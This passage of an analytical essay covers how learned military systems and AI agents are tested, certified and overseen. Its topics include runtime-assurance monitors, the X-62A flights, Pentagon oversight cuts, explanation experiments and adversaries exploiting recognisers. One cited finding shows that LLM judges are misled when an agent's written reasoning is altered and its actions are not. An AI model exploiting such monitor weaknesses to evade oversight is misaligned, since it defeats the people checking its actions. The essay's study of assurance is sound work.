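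A developer could arguably satisfy this wording with good documents about the network's architecture and training data, but the testers might still not know whether the sentinel recognises rifles or responds to anything long and thin. The directive requires some understanding of the technology, but its general policy does not specify that anyone must explain which information drives each choice or test that explanation.

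It also exempts some weapons from senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles by intercepting sudden or massed attacks. Patriot is the sort of system this describes. Exempt weapons still need testing, but three senior officials would not have to ask why a classification rule was so broad. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews of other weapons, but not the legal review.

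The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) turns this policy into procedures for operational testers. It warns that learned logic can depend on operating conditions in unexpected ways, which is a good reason to investigate how a system decides. The two 2025 guidebooks are more practical and describe tools for the investigation, such as cognitive instrumentation. The one on autonomous systems also warns that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. But the guidebooks are only advisory, so a programme manager who is short of time can choose other methods.

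The directive appears to have remained unamended in 2026. In July, Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions should be updated, because people could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

### British and European rules

Britain's wording comes closer to requiring a decision model. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), puts five ethical principles into practice, one of which is understanding. The relevant people must appropriately understand both an AI-enabled system and its outputs, and designers must build in the means for them to do so. To understand an output, a person needs some idea of why the system produced it. But the word "appropriately" leaves open how much people must understand, as it does in the American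 directive, and the principle includes no method for testers to check that someone's understanding is correct.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which regulates civil aviation, breaks the requirement down further in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, according to who needs the explanation. Developers and accident investigators need to find out how a learned component produced its results, which is close to what a decision model provides. A pilot or air traffic controller needs a brief, relevant explanation in time to act on it. A full decision model would be little use to a pilot who has ten seconds to accept or reject a suggested landing site.

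If developers cannot fully explain a network, the agency also allows them to limit the remaining risk with measures such as monitoring the component's output and providing a backup. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more independent systems for later. In November 2025, the agency began consulting on formal specifications based on this work.

This is the most useful of the approaches for learned components, because it calls for an explanation but covers cases where none is available. It doesn't transfer directly to weapons, because a military authority, unlike a civil regulator, has to assume that someone is trying to confuse the system for most of its working life.

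### Approval on measured performance alone

Some people would certify systems on their results and leave out the decision model. Medicine is a strong precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and regulators still approve drugs mainly on the results of trials.

Methods for explaining networks have a poor record, which supports this position. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, saliency maps highlighted a false cue even for networks that ignored it. An assurance case built on such a map could be worse than one with no explanation, because it would give the authority a bad reason to assume that good results will hold in new conditions.

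A system can be approved on its test results alone when trials are cheap, service conditions resemble the trials and a failure does little harm. For example, if software sorts satellite images for analysts who check each one, testers can run it on thousands of recent images, and an error wastes a few minutes.

Showing through testing that a system is safe is much harder when failures are rare and deadly. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation studied self-driving cars in 2016. They calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

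Developers would update the software many times in those years. After each update, they would have to start counting again or argue that the old miles still apply. To argue that, they would need to know how the update affects the car's decisions. In war, the enemy also changes the conditions.

Testers can also measure the wrong thing. CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. For example, a classifier may gain two points of accuracy on images that don't affect any mission.

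### Licensing a machine like a person

Another proposal is to test a machine the way a state tests a driver or a pilot. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems includes human performance standards among its methods for evaluating results. Most societies accept the result of a driving test, even though it lasts less than an hour and the examiner has no model of the applicant's brain.

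A human standard is useful for deciding how well a machine must perform. If trained engineers miss 3 per cent of mines, an authority may reasonably accept a machine that misses 1 per cent. The comparison is less informative about untested conditions, because examiners can't assume the same things about a network as about a person. The machine may also miss mines that no engineer would.

Networks also differ from people in that they can be copied, and every copy has the same faults. Suppose 1 per cent of people who pass a test, and 1 per cent of trained networks that pass it, have a dangerous habit that the test did not reveal. Among 200 human drivers, about two will have such a habit. If an army copies one network into 200 vehicles, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them has it and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The average is two in both cases, but an army can cope with two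 bad drivers more easily than with losing its whole fleet on one day.

Copying also makes everything one vehicle encounters evidence about the other 199, so a fleet builds a record much faster than any person does. The licensing analogy is therefore more attractive after fielding than before it, especially if the machines start with low-risk tasks.

### Runtime assurance and the X-62A

Runtime assurance limits the harm a system can do but does not explain the system's choices. A simple monitor tracks the system's physical state. When the system is about to leave safe limits, the monitor disconnects it and switches control to a thoroughly tested fallback.

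Suppose a drone must stay inside an assigned area. The monitor has to take over while there is still room to stop, at a distance from the boundary of

d_stop = v t + v² / (2a) + e

where v is the drone's speed, t is the delay before braking starts, a is the deceleration and e is the largest error in its estimated position. At 20 metres a second, with a delay of half a second, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and an error of 5 metres, the distance is 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres. At 30 metres a second, it is 132.5 metres. The calculation involves nothing about the network that flies the drone. Testers can replace that network every week, and the limit still holds as long as the sensors, brakes and monitor work.

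The US Air Force has used this idea with human pilots since 2014. A system on its F-16 fighters compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, whatever the reason for the dive. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

The most prominent trial of learned agents under such protection used the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test experimental control software. If the software exceeds set limits, the aircraft's computers disconnect it and return control to a safety pilot. In December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force Test Pilot School began flying the aircraft with agents that had learned air combat by trial and error in simulation. By September 2023, the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

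In September 2023, an agent fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. According to DARPA, the safety pilots on board never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights.

The flights show that a team can fly learned agents, and revise them quickly, before anyone can fully explain how the agents decide. They are weaker evidence of how safe the agents are. Even if every flight had used the same software, 21 flights without an accident would be consistent with an accident rate of up to 13 per cent per flight. The pilots did not have to take over in the dogfights, so those fights did not test whether a takeover would have worked.

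The protection on the X-62A also relied on people in the cockpit, and most future combat drones will not carry anyone. CNAS suggests that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies to reflect this difference. Crashing an uncrewed aircraft is expensive but puts fewer lives at risk, so testers may accept more crashes and learn faster.

Runtime assurance works only for dangers that a simple monitor can measure. It can keep the sentinel robot from firing outside its zone or after a certain hour, but it can't stop the robot from shooting a man with a shovel inside the zone. To do that, the monitor would have to tell shovels from rifles, and if testers had a checked program that could, they would put it in the robot itself.

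The fallback also has to be safe wherever the monitor might use it. A car can usually brake safely, but a military vehicle that stops under fire may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. The monitor also doesn't ensure that the mission succeeds. A drone that heads for the boundary on every flight would do no harm, but it would be useless. To predict how often a drone will head for the boundary, a commander would need a decision model or many trials.

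A good assurance case for a learned system would probably use both a monitor, to cover dangers that can be expressed as limits on speed, distance or area, and the decision model, to cover mistakes of identification and judgement. Testers can then tolerate a rougher decision model for choices that the monitor makes harmless, and concentrate their effort on the others.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

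In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods could support such promises. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and supplemented these with about a dozen interviews. For each practice, they worked out what must be true of a system for the test to be informative, and they arrived at eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken.

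The last column of the table restates each assumption in terms of the decision model d = g(u).

| Assumption | Meaning | Connection with the decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | The model justifies treating the cases in a class alike |
| Specifiable inputs | Testers know in advance what inputs the system will receive | The inputs limit what u can contain |
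| Fixed connections | The tools and platforms stay as they were at approval | A new tool can add to u and to the available choices |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | g, including any randomness, is the same in each trial |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The tested model still describes the system in service |
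| Stable objective | The goal stays as it was when testers designed the trials | The goal is part of the model |
| Composability | Tests of components are a reliable guide to the assembled system | Testers can combine models of the parts |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | The operator has a correct model |

Bounded behaviour, specifiable inputs, a stable objective and supervisability concern the decision model most directly. Repeatability and current evidence affect how long the model stays correct. Fixed connections and composability affect how much of the system the model covers.

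The first assumption fails in a scenario about an agent that assigns military units. The agent proposes to move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes to move the unit screening the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Both are reassignments of a single unit, so a tester who sorts outputs by type would put them in the same class and might test only the harmless one. To tell them apart, the tester has to know which information about the battle should change the choice, and whether the agent uses it.

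Another scenario shows why the model should include the goal. Suppose an agent changes the priorities of several headquarters. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence, or it may have misunderstood what the commander wanted. The new priorities would be the same in both cases, but a tester who knows what information led to the change can tell which happened.

Memory undermines the assumption that test evidence stays current. In a naval scenario, an agent maintains a picture of nearby ships and passes it from one watch to the next, without marking which parts are observations and which are its own inferences. The agent no longer behaves as it did in testing, because its stored conclusions have become part of u. The software version never changes, so nothing prompts a new test.

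Agents that work together introduce errors that testing each one alone would not reveal. Separate agents may produce sound plans for supply, attack and intelligence gathering, but if each plan assumes a different timetable, the fault appears only when someone combines them. Testing the agents together doesn't necessarily solve this. Richard and colleagues cite a comparison of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

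Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence can't support broad claims about learned military systems but could support narrower ones as methods mature. An authority could approve an agent for one defined role, such as advising on supply but not on targets. Makers of self-driving cars already limit their cars to defined roads, speeds and weather. Military planners will find this harder because they can't list everything an enemy might do.

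Testers could judge the steps an agent took as well as its final answer. Because people can't read thousands of long records, some researchers use another language model as the judge. Khalifa and colleagues (2026), cited in the review, found that such judges are easy to mislead. Changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using these judges for exploration and sorting, but not for certification.

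The closest equivalent to runtime assurance is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The program might block any order to move a unit that a person hasn't authorised. Some researchers express the requirement as a probability, since an agent whose choices involve chance can't be guaranteed to comply every time. Even an agent that complies in 99 per cent of independent runs has a 63 per cent chance of breaking the rule at least once in 100 runs.

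The review covers only published practice, so classified programmes may already have filled some of these gaps. It also leaves supervisability for later research, although official promises of human oversight rely heavily on that assumption. The Patriot crews' experience showed that an operator can hardly act as a safeguard if nobody has checked what the operator believes about the system.

### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

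The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon applies its principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that in February the Pentagon knew of 378 uses of AI. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one project each. The projects included systems that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

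EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven of the ten respondents expected continuous monitoring of their system's outputs after deployment, while three did not know whether anyone would do it. Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which call for verification and real-time monitoring.

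GAO cautions that the ten projects can't represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring still matter for any assurance case with lapse conditions, because four missed mines in a batch of 100 will not end the machine's approval if nobody records the misses.

The division responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. GAO recommended that the department address the shortage and clarify the role of its council on responsible AI. The department agreed, but by 22 October it had not made the changes, according to NPR. The department had shifted its priorities towards speed. A strategy issued in January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

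The office that oversees operational testing, which issued Manual 5000.101 in December 2024, has shrunk as well. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to drop every function that the law did not require and to reduce its staff, according to a separate GAO review. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Hegseth projected in his memo that the changes would save $300 million a year.

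Directive 3000.09 assigns this office much of the work that a decision model would support. The office sets standards for testing systems that change after their first operational test and for collecting data once they are in service. It also judges whether testing has been realistic enough. Thirty people can do some of this for a few large programmes, but they are unlikely to have time to examine how each of many learned systems makes its choices.

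Many programmes now receive no such examination. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition is a fast route meant to deliver prototypes or finished equipment within about five years. Defense News reports that the Pentagon's test office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on this route in February 2026. The office's staff warned that the armed services could use the fast routes to avoid legally required tests. The Department of Defense's directive requires appropriate testing of autonomous weapons whichever route a programme takes, but a change of route can remove oversight by the independent office that would have checked the developer's account of how the weapon decides.

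## Using the model to develop tactics

Approval limits how soldiers may use a system. Within those limits, they must decide for each mission whether to use it, and a decision model can help them. Armed forces put guidance on these decisions into tactics, techniques and procedures, which set out how to use a system and when not to use it.

Testers write the guidance by identifying, for each cue the system relies on, which conditions would remove or imitate it and how a crew could notice them in the field. The table shows the results for the drone that recognises vehicles by their contrast with the background. The drone succeeds in 97 per cent of cases in normal contrast and 65 per cent in low contrast.

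| Decision | Guidance for the crew | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where to use it | Roads and bare ground in good light | Vehicles stand out there |
| What to check first | Point the camera at a friendly vehicle on similar ground and see how clearly it stands out | Contrast depends on light, weather, paint and soil, so a forecast is not enough |
| When to withhold it | At dusk, in fog, or whenever the friendly vehicle blends in; send a patrol instead | In low contrast, the drone misses or misclassifies about a third of vehicles |
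| How to treat its answers | In low contrast, don't take "no vehicle" as proof that an area is empty | As above |

The crew judges the contrast itself, not whether the drone recognises the friendly vehicle. Even in low contrast, the drone would recognise the vehicle about two times in three, so one success would prove little. Testers can suggest checking the contrast only because they know it is the cue that matters.

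### Planning around a known weakness

An example shows when Porter and colleagues are right that a commander can plan around a predictable weakness. Suppose a commander has 100 missions, 20 of them in low contrast, and enough soldiers to send patrols on 20 missions. A patrol succeeds 90 per cent of the time in any light. If the contrast-dependent drone flew all 100 missions, it would succeed on 90.6 of them on average. A rival drone succeeds 93 per cent of the time, but nobody can predict when it will fail.

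With the first drone, the commander sends the patrols on the low-contrast missions and expects 95.6 successes (80 × 0.97 + 20 × 0.90). With the rival, the commander cannot tell which missions need a patrol, so the best plan is to use the drone on all 100 and expect 93 successes. The rival would have to succeed 95.6 per cent of the time to be as useful, which is five percentage points more than the first drone's success rate alone.

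The advantage disappears if the commander has no patrols and can't postpone a mission. Knowing that the drone will probably fail at dusk is then little help, and the rival is the better choice. So Porter and colleagues' claim holds only where users have an alternative.

Suppose the first drone succeeds on ten low-contrast missions in a row. If the model is right, the chance of this is 1.3 per cent (0.65^10), so the model is probably wrong. Stopping the patrols could still be a mistake, because the drone may have been responding to the dust that moving vehicles raise, in which case it will miss parked ones. The figure of 97 per cent in normal contrast may also have depended on dust, so the next mission is harder to plan despite the ten successes.

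### A simpler model for the operator

A tester's model of the drone might give success rates for each step, with error margins, but a soldier under fire can't use these. Porter and colleagues point out that overloaded people start dropping tasks, and checking a machine is an easy one to drop. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, suggest that operators need to understand what a system is for and when it will work more than they need to know exactly how it works.

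The simplest rule is not to fly the drone at dusk. Suppose 25 of the 100 missions take place at dusk, 15 of them in low contrast, and another five low-contrast missions take place by day. Crews who follow the rule fly 75 missions and succeed on 95 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent if they judged contrast perfectly. They also give up ten dusk missions on which the drone would have worked well. These drawbacks may be acceptable because the rule is easy to remember.

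Leaving out the reason does more harm when the unit moves to snowy ground. White vehicles on snow have little contrast even at noon, but a crew that knows only "not at dusk" has no reason to hold back. Razin and Alexander warn that explanations which oversimplify a system's reasons can lead people to trust it too much or too little. Here the crew trusts the drone too much on snow and too little on a bright evening. Adding the reason takes only a few words: "Not at dusk, because vehicles have to stand out."

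One experiment gives some idea of how much error an explanation can contain and still be useful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people a series of curves and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each. The answer depended on whether one short section of the curve held a peak or a valley, and a coloured band marked that section. For some groups, the researchers shifted the band so that it covered only part of the right section. Everyone had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 rounds without it.

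People whose band was fully correct predicted 69 per cent of the AI's choices, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the band overlapped the correct one by 85 per cent, accuracy was 62.5 per cent, a drop that could be chance. At 70 per cent overlap, accuracy was 54 per cent. Even with a perfect band, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern afterwards. A shifted band isn't quite the same as a simplified rule, because it directs people to the wrong thing instead of leaving something out. But a simplified rule such as "not at dusk" also directs people to the wrong thing when the light is good and the contrast is poor.

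### Experiments on predicting a system's next choice

This kind of guidance assumes that people predict a system better once someone has explained it to them, but the experimental evidence for that is mixed.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics. The students predicted whether a neural network would classify a film review as positive or negative, or whether it would classify a person as earning more than $50,000. They made predictions first without explanations and then with them. Half the network's answers were wrong by design, so students couldn't do well just by giving the correct answer.

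The study collected 2,166 responses. LIME's lists of influential features raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from about 71 per cent. Explanations that pointed to a similar known example raised accuracy by 9.5 points when students had to predict the effect of a change in the input. The other 18 comparisons showed no clear effect, and chance alone would produce about one apparent success in every 20 comparisons. Most margins of error were around ten points, so the study could have missed modest benefits. Students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

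The results were no better with an agent that acts over time. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people without AI training watch an agent play a simple war game. At each of 14 points, the participants predicted which of four areas the agent would attack, then saw its choice. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the agent's predicted rewards, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

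People who saw both explanations described the agent's reasoning significantly better at the end than those who saw neither. But no group's predictions improved as the game went on. At three of the 14 points, people with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. Some tried to weigh everything on the screen, while people without explanations used a simple rule, such as that the agent attacks the weakest enemy. When the agent did something counterintuitive, every group did no better than guessing. A soldier who can describe a machine's reasoning well may therefore still be unable to predict what it will do.

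In a later study of a language model, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a variation of the question. When people also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could be chance. Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question.

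*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used AI systems instead of people as the predictors. Explanations from two ordinary language models did not help them. After researchers trained the two models to give better explanations, these helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to work out which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. Participants were right 53 per cent of the time with a video of the agent in a similar situation, 35 per cent with a forecast of its rewards, 29 per cent with a description of its next action, and 22.5 per cent with a saliency map. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. This is a reason for trainers to show crews recordings of the machine at work, including its failures, before diagrams of its reasoning.

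Two studies had better results. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to an agent's behaviour and had a language model turn the relevant path through the tree into a sentence. People predicted the agent's next action more accurately with these sentences, and found them as helpful as a human expert's. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people were better at predicting which tasks a team of agents might do next when the explanation covered how the agents depended on one another. The study compared this explanation with a different one, rather than with no explanation.

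Explanations seem to help most when the input is a short list of named items. LIME's explanations helped when the input was facts about a person's job and education, but did not clearly help with film reviews. Zhang and colleagues' search-and-rescue agents moved between rooms and rubble on a small grid. A recogniser that works from raw images is harder to explain. Most of these experiments also explained single choices, whereas a crew's guidance describes classes of conditions. Testers could check such guidance in the same way, by asking crews to predict the machine's behaviour with and without it.

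### Relying too much or too little

Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate, which can lead to over-reliance. Towers and colleagues also found their participants overconfident. When participants were given descriptions of the agent's next action, their more confident answers were less accurate. Asking soldiers whether they understand a machine is therefore a poor way to test their understanding.

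Razin and Alexander treat the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a case of over-trust, which they trace partly to the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Trusting a system too little is also an error, because a useful machine then goes to waste. Porter and colleagues note that soldiers often leave equipment behind or switch it off, even when ordered to use it.

They recommend measuring trust for each task and condition, because most people asked whether they trust a system will answer "It depends". They also want some trials where using the system is optional. Suppose crews may choose between the drone and a patrol on 20 missions in normal contrast and 20 in low contrast. If they choose the drone 18 times in normal contrast and 17 times in low contrast, the guidance has failed and they are over-relying on the drone. If they choose it six times in normal contrast and once in low contrast,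 they understand its weakness but are underusing it in normal contrast, where it works well.

Such trials also test whether human oversight works. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

### The opponent's decision model

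An opponent can build a decision model too, by watching the system. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre of CNAS tells a well-known story about this that he heard from a DARPA official. Engineers spent six days with a group of US Marines, training a robot to detect people as the Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected.

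All eight Marines evaded detection by the robot. Two somersaulted across the open ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. A human guard would have noticed any of them. The Marines had supplied the robot's training data, which showed people walking, and they guessed that it might not recognise anything else. Without access to its software, they had formed a candidate model of its decisions and tested a case where the model's predictions differed from common sense.

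The story is second-hand, and newer detectors with broader training might well do better. But an ordinary trial would not have revealed this robot's weakness, because it would probably have performed excellently in another day of tests against walking Marines.

An opponent can also learn from the users' tactics. If the drone never flies at dusk, an enemy who watches for a few weeks can guess that it performs poorly in low contrast. If the enemy then makes 60 of its 100 movements in low contrast and patrols cover only 20 of those, the commander's expected successes fall from 95.6 to about 83. The rival drone would still have 93 expected successes, unless the enemy found its weakness first. A predictable weakness helps whichever side knows about it, so commanders need to vary their routines and keep another way to cover the gap.

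### Measuring exploits against corrections

Porter and colleagues suggest that testers could measure the race between exploits and corrections in days, money or the number of encounters.

The proposal includes no formula, but a simple one shows what matters. If an opponent finds an exploit F days after a version enters service, and a correction reaches every machine C days later, the fleet is vulnerable for a share of the time equal to

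C / (F + C)

With F = 60 and C = 20, that is 25 per cent. If the correction takes 120 days instead of 20, it is 67 per cent. Both figures assume that each correction works and that the next exploit takes as long to find as the last. Testers can check whether the corrections work by trying old exploits on every new version.

Porter and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's team of programs for the video game Dota 2. In its first game against professionals in 2018, the team started well, but the players worked out its strategy and how to beat it before the game ended. A retrained version beat the world champions the next year. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and some players learned to win consistently. Opponents adapted in hours or days, while OpenAI took months.

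A military red team, a group that plays the enemy, can estimate F before a system enters service. The estimate is only a guide, because a real enemy may have more people, more time or a captured machine. C includes noticing the exploit, retraining, retesting and distributing the new version. Developers can shorten it by skipping tests, but that would be unwise. For attacks on the network's inputs, Porter and colleagues suggest a separate defensive layer that detects them. Developers could update that layer quickly without changing the network that testers have certified.

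### Sharing the model or keeping it secret

Crews need the decision model to use a system well, but an enemy could obtain any copy of it. Allies also have a claim to the model. If British planners had known Patriot's classification rule, they could have insisted on a transponder check before the Tornado approached the battery.

Keeping the model secret delays the enemy's discovery of an exploit. If discovery takes 90 days instead of 60, the vulnerable share falls from 25 to 18 per cent. But soldiers who don't know the model are less likely to recognise an exploit and report it. If correction then takes 30 days instead of 20, the share returns to 25 per cent. The share depends only on the ratio of correction time C to discovery time F, so secrecy reduces it only if it slows discovery proportionally more than correction. This calculation leaves out the missions lost because crews who don't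 know the model use the system in the wrong conditions.

The decision model cannot stay secret either, because an enemy who captures a machine can feed it inputs and record its choices. Porter and colleagues warn that someone with enough of these records can recreate the decision system even if its software is encrypted. They want machines to have protection against tampering, which testers must also check because an enemy might trigger it to disable the machine.

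Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy will learn how a cipher works, so they keep only the key secret, because they can change it quickly. A recogniser has no such key, and the nearest equivalent to changing one is retraining, which is slow and may not remove the weakness.

The best choice depends on how easily an enemy could discover the weakness and how soon developers could correct it. Hiding the drone's need for contrast from its own crews achieves little, since the enemy can infer it from when the drone flies. If a weakness depends on a cue that an enemy is unlikely to find by chance, and a correction is a few weeks away, commanders can reasonably tell crews and allies which conditions to avoid and share the reason only with a small group until the weakness is corrected. If no correction is expected, commanders should also tell crews the reason, because crews may have to recognise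 the weakness in conditions that nobody listed.
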